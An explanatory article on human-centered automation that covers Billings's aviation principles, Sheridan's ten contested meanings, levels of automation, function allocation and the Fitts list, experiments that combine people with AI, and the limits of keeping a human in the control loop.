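# Human-centered automation: ten meanings and the qualification each one needs

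## Where the phrase comes from and its ten meanings

Human-centered automation is an engineering approach that fits automatic systems to the people who work with them. Designers had previously tended to automate whatever the technology allowed and leave the rest to people. Automation here means any device or program that carries out a function a person did or could have done, such as an aircraft's autopilot or a car's cruise control. The operator is the person who uses, watches or directs the automation, and may be neither its owner nor one of the people it affects. Researchers studying airliner cockpits popularized the phrase in the 1990s. It has since spread to cars, hospitals, control rooms and AI systems, and now has at least ten meanings, some of which conflict.

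### The airlines' request for a philosophy

The new airliners of the 1980s flew with two pilots instead of the three that earlier types needed, because automatic systems had taken over much of the third crew member's work. US airline accident rates stayed level or fell during the first ten years of these aircraft. Even so, the Air Transport Association, the trade body for US airlines, put automation first in its national plan to improve safety by studying human performance. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), the NASA researcher Charles Billings started from this apparent contradiction and found two opposite trends in the reports on individual accidents.

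Ground-proximity warning systems, which alert a crew when the aircraft is getting too close to terrain, entered airline service in 1975, and the number of crashes in which pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground then dropped sharply. But automation had also played a part in several accidents and a larger number of lesser incidents. Before a Northwest accident at Detroit and a Delta accident at Dallas, the crews had apparently skipped the required check of the aircraft's configuration, and the device that should have warned them of the omission gave no warning. Manufacturers had installed such devices as a second line of defense, but Billings suggested that crews had come to treat them as the first after years of dependable service. In an Indian Airlines accident at Bangalore, the automation worked as its designers intended, but in a mode (a setting that changes what the same command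 does) that was unsafe at that point in the flight.

These cases show that automation had produced a new kind of accident, but they do not show that it had made flying more dangerous on balance, and Billings did not think it had. He argued that the problem was urgent because forecasters expected passenger numbers to rise by 75 percent by the end of the century, so even a constant accident rate would mean more crashes.

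The airline association drew a broader lesson in its 1989 plan. It wrote that during the 1970s and early 1980s the industry had thought it right to automate as much as possible, and that the accidents now put that assumption in doubt. It said the industry lacked "a scientifically based philosophy of automation" that would describe the circumstances in which a task should go to the machine or to the pilot. Most of what the airlines later received was a set of principles rather than a description of those circumstances.

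### Billings's definition and principles

Billings defined human-centered automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". He regarded automation as a tool or resource. It might have some intelligence and carry out a task more or less independently, but the operator would remain responsible for directing it.

He also excluded fully autonomous systems from human-centered automation by definition, because no person has a critical role in them once their designers have finished. Fully manual systems fall outside the definition too, since they contain no automation. A pilotless aircraft with a perfect safety record would still not qualify as human-centered, so the definition cannot be used to decide whether anyone should build one.

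Billings did give reasons for keeping a pilot. He accepted that the automation of 1991 could already do nearly all of the continuous control in a flight and most of the separate tasks. But weather, aircraft and computers all go wrong in ways that designers have not foreseen, as when an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically at Sioux City in 1989. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and think in abstractions, and Billings doubted that computers would match the resulting flexibility soon, if ever. This is partly a judgment about the machines of his time, and better machines could overturn it. His principles have a different starting point, which is responsibility, and they run as a chain:

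1. The pilot bears the final responsibility for the safety of the flight, and so must be in command. American regulations give the captain nearly unlimited authority for this reason.
2. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved. Involvement means an active role, either in flying the aircraft or in managing the people and machines that fly it.
3. To be involved, the pilot must be informed, through a continuing flow of data on the state and progress of the flight.
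4. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, both to stay on top of the situation and because automatic systems fail.
5. The automation must therefore be predictable. A pilot recognizes a fault by comparing what the system is doing with a mental picture of what it normally does.
6. The automation must also monitor the pilot, since people fail too.
7. Pilot and automation must each have knowledge of the other's intent. Without it, a monitor cannot tell an error from a deliberate change of plan.

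Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. The step from monitoring to predictability is almost a matter of logic, because nobody can notice a departure from the normal without an idea of what normal is. Other writers dispute the step from responsibility to command. The requirement of involvement is loose, because it covers both a pilot with both hands on the controls and one who types a route into a computer and watches for six hours. Two manufacturers could build very different cockpits and both claim, in good faith, to have met it.

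Billings meant the principles to raise questions that a design team should answer before it starts, not to serve as a designer's handbook, and he expected readers to argue with him. He was also writing about trained airline pilots, who work under laws that establish who is in charge. That setting supplies much of what his principles leave unsaid. A driver who bought a car last week, or a nurse who shares a ward's infusion pumps with a dozen colleagues, lacks that background, so the principles lose much of their content when someone applies them there unchanged.

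### Sheridan's list

Thomas Sheridan, a professor of engineering and applied psychology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among the first to question what the phrase meant. In the subtitle of *Human centered automation*, Sheridan (1995) asked whether it was an oxymoron or common sense. He wrote that the idea was fashionable but that its precise meaning was "not well or commonly understood". Designers keep a person in the system to monitor and supervise the automation and to take over when it fails, but he noted it had become evident that people in those roles "may not perform well". If that is right, a system can be designed around a human and still depend on that person for tasks that the design makes hard to do well.

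Two years later the National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter in a report on air traffic control, opened its discussion of the phrase in nearly the same words and then listed eighteen meanings people had given it. Six are Billings's requirements: that the operator be involved, be informed and be able to monitor the automation, and that the automation be predictable, monitor the operator and share knowledge of intent. Two more concern cheap training and similarity between models of the same equipment. The other ten are, with small changes of wording, the list Sheridan later gave in *Humans and Automation* (2002), a textbook on designing systems that people and machines run together. The table below follows the adapted version in The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a set of workshop slides that places an objection beside each meaning.

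| | Human-centered automation means... | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | giving people the tasks that suit them best and automation the tasks that suit it best | nobody agrees on how to do this |
| 2 | making the operator a supervisor of automatic control systems | for many tasks direct manual control may be best |
| 3 | keeping the operator in the decision and control loop | people can handle only control tasks with a bandwidth below one hertz |
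| 4 | keeping the operator as final authority over the automation | this is not always safest, and in many systems the human is not to be trusted |
| 5 | making the operator's job easier, more enjoyable or more satisfying | acceptable only if the system performs no worse |
| 6 | empowering the operator as far as possible | the sense of power may be false |
| 7 | supporting the operator's trust | too much trust and too little are both serious problems |
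| 8 | giving the operator all the information he or she should want | too much information overwhelms |
| 9 | minimizing human error and variation in response | a good system tolerates some error |
| 10 | achieving the best combination of human and automatic control, judged by explicit objectives | explicit objectives are often missing |

The objections differ in kind, which affects how each principle could be repaired. The objection to supervision, the control loop and final authority is that they give the wrong answer for some tasks, so a repair has to specify which tasks. Everyone can accept task allocation and the best combination as aims, but neither comes with a procedure for reaching it. Trust, information and the reduction of error each do harm past a certain point, which the principle doesn't specify. Ease and enjoyment can reduce performance. The problem with empowerment is that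 an operator's feeling of control may not match the operator's actual control.

Only one objection in the table contains a number, a bandwidth limit of one hertz. Bandwidth is the rate, in cycles per second (hertz), at which a process changes and needs correction. The limit may or may not be right, but a designer can measure the bandwidth of a process and compare it with the limit to decide whether the objection applies. The other nine objections are reasonable warnings, but the designer has to guess when they apply.

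The meanings also conflict with each other. The National Research Council noted that a supervisor is out of the inner control loop for short or long periods, so a design that follows the second entry in the table departs to that extent from the third. Keeping variation in operators' responses to a minimum is hard to reconcile with giving them an interface flexible enough to empower them. A company that advertises human-centered automation without saying which sense it means has therefore made no promise that a customer could check.

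### Levels of automation

Much of the argument over these meanings concerns degree, and engineers have a common scale for it. It grew out of work on supervisory control, an arrangement in which a person sets goals for automatic systems, watches them and steps in when needed. Sheridan and his colleague W. L. Verplank drew up the first version in 1978 for remotely operated undersea equipment. In the form that later writers mostly use, it has ten levels:

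| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
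| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it |
| 10 | The computer does everything and ignores the person |

The numbering is not quite standard. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) lists nine levels, omitting the ninth level above. Sheridan wanted to ease the long quarrel over whether pilots and air traffic controllers should stay "in the loop". He argued that this is a matter of degree and that the real debate is over which level to choose.

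A single machine can operate at several levels of automation. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, described a scheme that splits the work into acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting, with a separate level for each. The user of an office photocopier, for example, can have it sort and staple the copies, only sort them, or do neither, and each choice puts the action at a different level. The collision avoidance system in airliners gathers and analyzes data on nearby traffic without help. Its decision-making is at level 4, because it advises the crew to climb or descend and leaves the maneuver to them. Critics of the scale include Shneiderman (2020), who treats the degree of automation and the degree of human control as two separate dimensions.

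Even a rough scale of automation can expose a disagreement that the phrase "human-centered automation" hides. The National Research Council wrote that Billings's view would seem to exclude levels such as 9 and 10 for complex mental work. Inagaki set the limit much lower. He interpreted the principle that a human must keep final authority, which he also traced to Billings, as ruling out any design at level 6 or above.

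The two readings differ on levels 6, 7 and 8, and some real equipment operates at these levels. Inagaki gives the example of a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is near. If the pilot pulls up hard, the system does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the escape maneuver, which puts it at level 6. This system breaks a principle of human-centered automation on Inagaki's reading, but not on the Council's. Both are careful readings of one author, yet following them would lead an engineer to opposite decisions about installing a device that could save an unconscious pilot.

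### What a usable principle has to state

In 2014, twenty-five years after the airline association's plan, Sheridan was still calling for a policy on automation with clear guidelines on authority and responsibility. The association had already identified what was missing when it asked for circumstances to be specified. Designers can use a principle when it comes with a qualification, which is a statement of the task and person for which the principle holds, in what time, and by what measured result. Two competent designers could then agree that a design breaks the principle.

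The task has to be considered because people want different levels of automation for different tasks. The National Research Council remarked that most people would be content with an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or higher, but would want a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or 1, if they wanted one at all.

The person matters because operators differ in more than their training. Sheridan considered it well established by experiment that some people need far longer than average to understand a situation and act correctly, especially under stress. A rule that holds for the average operator may therefore fail for many actual operators. The time available also matters, because a pilot who could resolve a fault in ten minutes may be unable to do so in ten seconds. Sheridan warned that diagnosing a failure and recovering manual control sometimes takes a person much longer than the designers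 expected.

The measured result is the part people most often leave out, and a simulation by Inagaki, Furukawa and Niwa shows why it matters. They modeled the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear reactor's steam generator and compared automation levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the sequence of tasks, but level 7 was best for the operator's mental workload. The operators were simulated, so the result is only weak evidence of how a real crew would cope. It does show that the best level of automation for one procedure in one plant can depend on what the designer chooses to measure.

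We can try the test on Billings's third principle, "The pilot must be informed." It names only a person, and any cockpit maker could probably claim to follow it. A narrower rule would be that when the collision avoidance system tells a trained airline crew to climb or descend, its display must let them begin the maneuver within five seconds in at least 95 of 100 simulator trials. Inagaki gives five seconds as the response time for this system; the 95 is invented for this example, and a regulator might choose another figure. Two designers could run the trials and agree on whether the display passes, even if they disagreed about almost everything else. They might still think the rule is a poor one, because a crew can respond in four seconds to an instruction that is wrong. The test shows whether a principle can guide a design, but judging whether it guides the design well takes evidence about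 the task itself.

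## Giving each task to whoever does it better

The first meaning in Sheridan's list is about forty years older than the phrase "human-centered automation". For each function in a system, a designer compares a person with a machine and gives the function to whichever performs it better. Engineers call this function allocation. Sheridan objected that nobody agrees on how to do it, and some of his colleagues doubt that the comparison makes sense.

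### Comparison, leftovers and cost

Inagaki, using a classification by the engineer William Rouse, calls this rule comparison allocation. He distinguishes it from leftover allocation, in which machines get every function engineers know how to automate and people get the rest, and from economic allocation, in which a person keeps a function if automating it would cost more than employing someone.

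The rules can assign the same function differently. Suppose a person reads a gauge correctly 98 times in 100, and a camera reads it correctly 95 times in 100 at a tenth of the cost. The person would read the gauge under comparison allocation, but the camera would read it under leftover and economic allocation. If the camera were more accurate but more expensive than the person, the person would read the gauge only under economic allocation.

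Leftover allocation, which gives people whatever functions can't be automated, is probably the usual practice. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) wrote that the predominant view among engineers is to automate as much as possible, and that many control engineers see the person as a disturbance to design out of the system. The rule requires no data on people, but it gives no reason to expect that the remaining functions will form a job someone can do. Inagaki noted that operators may not know whether they or the automation are responsible for a given function. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) calls automating whenever feasible a poor design rule that may even harm the system's overall capacity to respond.

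*Function Allocation* (2025), a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a more careful procedure. The designer asks whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, the designer has to divide the tasks. So a designer who could automate everything, but doesn't have to, must still decide who does what, whereas leftover allocation would give the machine everything.

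### The 1951 Fitts list

The best-known comparison comes from ten psychologists who advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on research for a future air traffic control system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists six abilities at which people do better and five at which machines do. Engineers call it the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

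| Better in 1951 | Ability | Reason or example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting small amounts of light or sound | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night |
| People | Perceiving patterns | People recognize their own car in any light and from any angle |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned for |
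| People | Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | A controller draws on similar emergencies, including ones merely heard about |
| People | Reasoning inductively | Nobody had built a machine that could form new principles from data |
| People | Exercising judgment | An emergency may not exactly match any earlier one |
| Machines | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly | Disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin a recovery on instruments |
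| Machines | Repetitive, routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored |
| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | People have difficulty erasing what they have just held in mind |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machines are more efficient at both simple and complex computations |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | A person works effectively on only one demanding problem at a time |

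Fitts and colleagues hedged the list heavily. They compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They rated some of their statements as little better than informed opinion. They wrote that researchers could not settle the best division of labor without norms for human performance on particular tasks, figures for how much individuals vary, and common measures for comparing a person with a particular machine. They also thought that for any fixed budget, one combination of people and machines would probably work best.

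Their strongest warning was about monitoring, which is not among the eleven abilities. They thought people were poor monitors because they grow inattentive during long periods of inactivity and sometimes fall asleep, and they proposed that machines should generally monitor people. This is an argument against leftover allocation, because a system automated as far as possible leaves its operators with little to do except watch.

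Machines have since overtaken people on much of the human half of the list. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) named chess, face recognition, lip-reading and answering factual questions as activities in which computers could beat people under certain circumstances. They added that machine learning had enabled computers to reason inductively. In 2014 Sheridan called the list "well out of date" because sensors and computers clearly exceeded people in many of the abilities listed as human strengths. Flexibility and judgment are harder to score because one has to choose a task before measuring either.

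### Objections to the list

Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and by 1965 Alphonse Chapanis, another of the ten psychologists, was also among its critics. The simplest objection is that the list's entries go out of date. Cummings wrote in 2014 that computer vision lagged far behind human vision in many respects, and that a driverless car would find a traffic officer's gestures extremely difficult to follow. That would be a poor guide for a designer today, but designers can deal with this objection by measuring human and machine performance again.

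The entries' generality is harder to fix. Sheridan pointed out that using the list requires context-specific data, most of which do not exist. Cummings tried to supply some of the missing context by sorting tasks by the kind of thinking they require and how uncertain the situation is. In her view, automation suits practiced skills when uncertainty is low and sensors are reliable. Self-driving mining trucks meet these conditions, and they repeat their routes so precisely that programmers have to add some variation to keep them from wearing ruts in the road. A route planner follows rules just as reliably, but it can choose a bad route if it has no information about an accident or a storm.

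Another objection is that tasks are harder to separate than a list implies. In air traffic control, a machine may be better at tracking aircraft and a person better at handling an unforeseen emergency, so the list would give tracking to the machine and emergencies to the controller. But Fitts and colleagues observed that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. Automating the tracking can therefore weaken the controller's ability to handle emergencies, which was the reason for keeping a controller.

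A fixed split also doesn't allow for changes over time. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner's lateral navigation, which controls its path over the ground, and vertical navigation, which controls its height. Pilots usually handle both during takeoff, often hand both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. If each function had to stay with either the pilots or the automation for the whole flight, a designer would have only four possible arrangements, and Inagaki considered none of them practical.

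Some divisions of tasks between people and automation do work, even under pressure. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines in 2009, the captain decided to ditch in the Hudson River. Cummings notes that after a complete engine failure, this type of aircraft automatically trims itself and computes the ideal glide speed, which pilots find hard to maintain by hand. The captain could choose where to land while the automation helped keep the glide stable. The objection therefore doesn't rule out dividing tasks, but it is a reason to check how much each task depends on the others.

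Handing over a task also changes the work that remains. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so a designer cannot substitute one for the other and expect everything else to stay the same. Every division of tasks creates extra work in coordinating the team's members. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* calls this work "teamwork functions" and distinguishes it from the tasks that achieve the team's goals. Skills can also change gradually, as when pilots who routinely use automatic landing become worse at landing by hand. A designer who compares a person and a machine on one isolated task will miss both effects, but a trial of the whole arrangement can detect them if it runs for long enough.

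The most theoretical objection is a paradox that the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan raised in 1963: if a person is comparable to a machine, a machine can replace that person. James Reason later put it as a dilemma: if engineers can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if they cannot, the task needs human flexibility. De Winter and Dodou replied that the list explicitly credits people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically. Machine learning weakens both the dilemma and the reply. Engineers can now train a system to recognize faces without knowing how to write down the way anyone does it, so a task no longer needs a person just because nobody can describe it exactly.

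### Whether allocation can be rational

By the 1990s, some practitioners had lost patience with formal function allocation. In 1993, Robert Fuld argued from his own experience that it was a problematic and frustrating way to do practical design. Hancock and Scallen, in *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996), were less troubled by the criticism than by the lack of response to it, since major textbooks still championed the method.

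A public debate followed at the 1997 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. *Can the Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever Be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) gives the resolution as "allocating functions between humans and machines can never be done on a rational basis". Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for it, and David Woods and Peter Hancock spoke against it. Chapanis commented at the end.

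The opponents of the resolution were not defenders of the Fitts list. Hancock and Scallen had written a year earlier that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the list's terms. Five years later, Woods and Dekker advised developers to stop asking "who does what" and ask instead how automation could become an effective team player. Someone can hold such views and still reject the resolution if "rational" means "for good reasons" and does not require a formula. The word "never" also makes the resolution easy to defeat, because a single task that a designer can divide on good evidence disproves it.

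De Winter and Dodou defended the list on different grounds. They treated it as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers have automated, and found that it met all six of their criteria, including plausibility, simplicity and fit with observed practice, even though some of its eleven statements may no longer hold. In existing systems, machines mostly collect data and run the automatic controls, while people diagnose, plan and decide, much as one would predict from the list.

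The defense describes past practice well, but it gives a designer little help. Leftover allocation would have produced much the same pattern, because for decades the functions engineers could automate were largely the ones machines did better. The good fit with past practice therefore cannot show that designers compared people with machines, or that they should have.

### Experiments with people and AI

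The most direct evidence on the principle comes from experiments that test a person alone, a machine alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive figure means the combination did better.

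| Combination compared with | Tasks | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of person and AI alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of person and AI alone | Decisions among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of person and AI alone | Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of person and AI alone | Person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
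| Better of person and AI alone | AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better on average with AI than without it, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better, would have produced better results. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance because it rests on 34 effect sizes, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

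These experiments rarely tested task allocation. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their four effect sizes averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain. The negative overall result is therefore mostly evidence against having a person review a machine's answers, and it provides little evidence about dividing the work.

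Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. They cite experiments that used the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying bird images were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Both tasks involve perceiving patterns, so a designer could not have used the list's single entry for patterns to decide which one to give to people.

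In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier analysis to cover generative AI, pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them included before. People and AI working together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35. The shortfall is based on the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two performed similarly on creation tasks.

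The update also gives some support to dividing the work. Combinations did better against both baselines when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, the researchers did not assign experiments to one arrangement or the other, so experiments that divided the labor may have differed in other ways too. They also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

The update's method is also relevant to the Fitts list. AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose 2,403 for full review and extracted results from 420 papers, with a few small checks by the researchers. An engineer in 1951 would have relied on human judgment to decide whether an experiment meets a set of criteria.

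### When a second opinion helps

Adding a capable person to a better machine can lower accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the machine gets 900 right and the person gets 800 right. Their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the machine is right or wrong.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 720 | 180 |
| Machine wrong | 80 | 20 |

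They disagree on 260 cases. If the person settles a share *p* of these correctly, the pair is right in 720 + 260*p* cases. To beat the machine's 900, *p* must be greater than 180/260, or about 0.69, which is the share the person would get right by always accepting the machine's answer. Tossing a coin would give 850 correct answers on average, and a person who always sticks to their own first answer would get 800.

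A person who is right 80 percent of the time overall is right in only 80 of the 260 disputed cases, or 31 percent. To settle 69 percent of these disagreements correctly, the person has to recognize most of the cases in which they should give way. The hotel-review figures fit this pattern. If errors there were independent, people settled about 60 percent of the disagreements correctly and needed about 69 percent to match the AI.

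Independence is a generous assumption, because a blurred image is hard for both people and machines. If their individual scores stayed the same but both were wrong on 60 cases instead of 20, they would disagree on only 180. The person would then have to decide 78 percent of those correctly to match the machine's score, and even deciding all of them correctly would give the pair 940 correct cases instead of 980.

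Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes when people and AI work together. The same arithmetic clarifies this warning. Suppose the machine improves from 900 correct answers to 950 and the person still settles 70 percent of disagreements correctly. The pair's score rises from 902 to 921, but the pair goes from 2 ahead of the machine alone to 29 behind, so there is no longer a case for involving the person in every decision.

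### The qualification

The principle is useful when a designer has measured how well both people and the machine do the task. The people tested should resemble those who will do the job, the machine should be the version that will go into service, and both should work on real cases in the time the job allows. The designer should test again with each new version of the machine, and should not rely on old scores or a general belief that people are good at judgment.

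The gain must also justify the extra work of the handover. If the person settles 75 percent of the disagreements correctly in the original example, the pair gets 915 cases right, 15 more than the machine. But the person has to judge all 1,000 cases to find the disagreements, which takes almost 17 hours at one minute each, not counting second looks. Fifteen fewer errors could justify that time in cancer screening, but probably not in sorting invoices.

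Finally, someone must be able to tell which cases should go to the person and which to the machine, preferably before the work begins. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases are of a recognizable kind, such as blurred images, on which the machine is right 50 times and the person 80 times. If the person takes these and the machine takes the other 900, getting 850 right, the total is 930 correct, and the person has judged only 100 cases. To reach the same total by settling disagreements in the original example, the person would have to judge every case and be right in 81 percent of the disputes.

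These conditions are hardest to meet for rare emergencies. No airline has records of enough ditchings to compare captains with computers. Simulator trials can supply some of the missing data, but only for failures that someone has thought to simulate. For other failures, a designer who assigns the decision to the captain is relying on informed opinion, as Fitts and colleagues were in 1951.

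## Keeping the human in the loop

A designer who gives a person part of a task must also decide whether the process will wait for that person. Sheridan's list includes the principle of keeping the operator in the decision and control loop. A control loop is a cycle in which a person or machine senses the state of a process, decides on a correction, acts, and senses the result. Strictly speaking, a person is in the loop when the cycle cannot finish without them. A driver steering by hand is in the loop, and so is a loan officer if the bank's software cannot issue a loan without the officer's approval.

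### In the loop, on the loop and informed

Many writers use the phrase more loosely. Wilson and colleagues quote a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level", which they consider so vague that it is practically meaningless. A simple way to distinguish the possible meanings is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Position | If the person does nothing | Levels of automation |
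|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The process stops or fails | 1 to 5 |
| On the loop | The process continues, though the person could have stepped in | 6 |
| In the information loop | The process continues, and the person can learn what happened | 7 and 8 |

The boundary between the last two rows is not sharp, because someone who learns of an action at level 7 may still have time to reverse it.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) compares three ways of parking a car. A driver who parks by hand is in the loop, judging the situation and correcting the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. A driver with automatic parking is on the loop, choosing the space and starting the maneuver but able to halt it if a group of small children approaches. An owner who walks away while a driverless car looks for a space is neither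 in the loop nor on it.

Barshi, writing in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*, calls being on the loop the tricky option, though it may sound like an easy compromise. The person's only job is to make sure the automation does what its designers intended, and Fitts and colleagues thought people did this kind of monitoring poorly.

In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop usually means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. A company could therefore describe a manager who receives a weekly report as "in the loop", while its customers imagine that the manager approves each decision.

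### The one-hertz limit

Sheridan's objection to this principle was that people can handle only control tasks with a bandwidth below one hertz. Antilock brakes, for example, release and reapply pressure several times a second. No driver could do this by foot in response to each slip of a wheel, so keeping the driver in that loop would mean giving up antilock braking.

A model by the engineer Duane McRuer explains why a limit of about this size exists. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) described experiments in which an operator watched an error on a screen and moved a small stick to reduce it. The operator adapted to what the stick controlled. When it set the speed of the output, the operator moved it in proportion to the error, with a delay of about 0.14 seconds. When it set the acceleration, which is harder to control, the operator responded to how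 fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds.

Because people compensate in this way, the person and the machine together behave much the same for many different machines, at least near the frequency that matters for stability. The pair acts like a gain, which scales the correction to the error, followed by an integration, which adds up the corrections over time, and a pure delay *T*. The gain determines the crossover frequency *C*, at which the response returning around the loop is as large as the error that caused it. At much lower frequencies the output follows its target closely, and at much higher ones the feedback has almost no effect.

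The limit follows from these elements. Engineers measure frequency here in radians per second, and one hertz is 2π, or about 6.3, radians per second.

1. Suppose the error swings back and forth as a smooth wave with frequency *ω*. The integration makes the correction lag by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and the delay adds a further *ωT*.
2. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, or π radians, the correction pushes the error in the direction it is already going. This happens when *ωT* = π/2.
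3. The response at that frequency is *C*/*ω* times as large as the error. The swings die out only if this ratio is below one, so *C* must be less than *ω*, which is π/(2*T*).

Control is therefore stable only while *C* × *T* is below π/2. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the crossover frequency must stay below 5.2 radians per second, or about 0.8 hertz. In hertz, the limit is 1/(4*T*), so one full cycle at the crossover frequency must last longer than four delays. A delay of 0.25 seconds gives a limit of exactly one hertz.

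The measurements in McRuer and Krendel's report show that the ceiling depends on the machine. When the stick set the speed of the output, crossover was 4.75 radians per second (0.76 hertz) with a delay of 0.18 seconds, for which the ceiling would be 1.4 hertz. When the stick set the acceleration, crossover fell to 3.25 radians per second (0.52 hertz) and the delay rose to 0.33 seconds, which would lower the ceiling to 0.76 hertz. Sheridan's one hertz is therefore a reasonable round number, but too high for a machine that is hard to control.

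A stable loop can also be too inaccurate to use. McRuer and Krendel derived an approximate rule that the mean squared error is (*B*/*C*)²/3 times the target's mean squared movement, where *B* is the target's bandwidth and *C* is the crossover frequency. If the target moves at up to 0.25 hertz and crossover is at 0.75 hertz, the ratio is 1/27, so the typical error is about 19 percent of the target's typical movement. Reducing that to 10 percent would require a target that moves no faster than about 0.13 hertz. A designer who needs precision should therefore start from the largest acceptable error, and may find that the usable bandwidth is far below one hertz.

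The model assumes that the target moves unpredictably and that the person reacts only to the error. People do better when they can see what is coming or have learned a pattern, which is how a drummer can play many beats a second. The model applies only to steady behavior lasting at least 5 to 10 seconds, so it cannot describe the first moments of an emergency. It treats the person's irregular movements as added noise. The measurements also came from well-trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention, so a tired driver who is also talking to a passenger will probably do worse.

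Slow processes can become unstable for the same reason if the delay is long enough. Sheridan, Corker and Nadler (2006), in *Final Report and Recommendations for Research on Human-Automation Interaction*, considered a plan to regulate the flow of aircraft into airports by measuring traffic upstream, which could add a 20-minute delay to the loop. Their simulations showed that such a delay can make the flow unstable if control is continuous. By the four-delays rule, this loop could correct only changes that take longer than 80 minutes per cycle. The time controllers need to assess a situation and decide adds to the delay. So the principle of keeping a person in a control loop needs both a limit on the error and a comparison of how fast the process changes with how long the whole loop takes to respond.

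### Two thousand approvals a day

Time also limits an official who approves benefit claims, even though the official has no moving target to follow. An official who must approve 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day has 14.4 seconds for each, with no breaks. This arrangement meets the strict definition, since no claim can go ahead without the official.

Someone who reads four words a second can read about 58 words in that time, if opening the file and recording the decision take no time. The official can notice a missing signature or an absurd amount that quickly, but cannot read a case file and reach an independent judgment, and so can catch only errors that are obvious from a summary. If the software also writes the summary, it may leave out the fact that would reveal its mistake.

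If a proper review takes four minutes, the official can complete 120 a day, or 6 percent of the claims. If the software gets 1 percent of its decisions wrong, it makes 20 errors a day, and a random sample of 120 would contain 1.2 of them on average. Random checks can show within a few weeks that a system is making too many errors, but they don't help most of the people affected by those errors. Checking the most doubtful claims would help more of them, if the official can find those claims without relying on the faulty software.

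Some human reviews have been very quick. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. When they did not match, a doctor signed the denial. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine claims.

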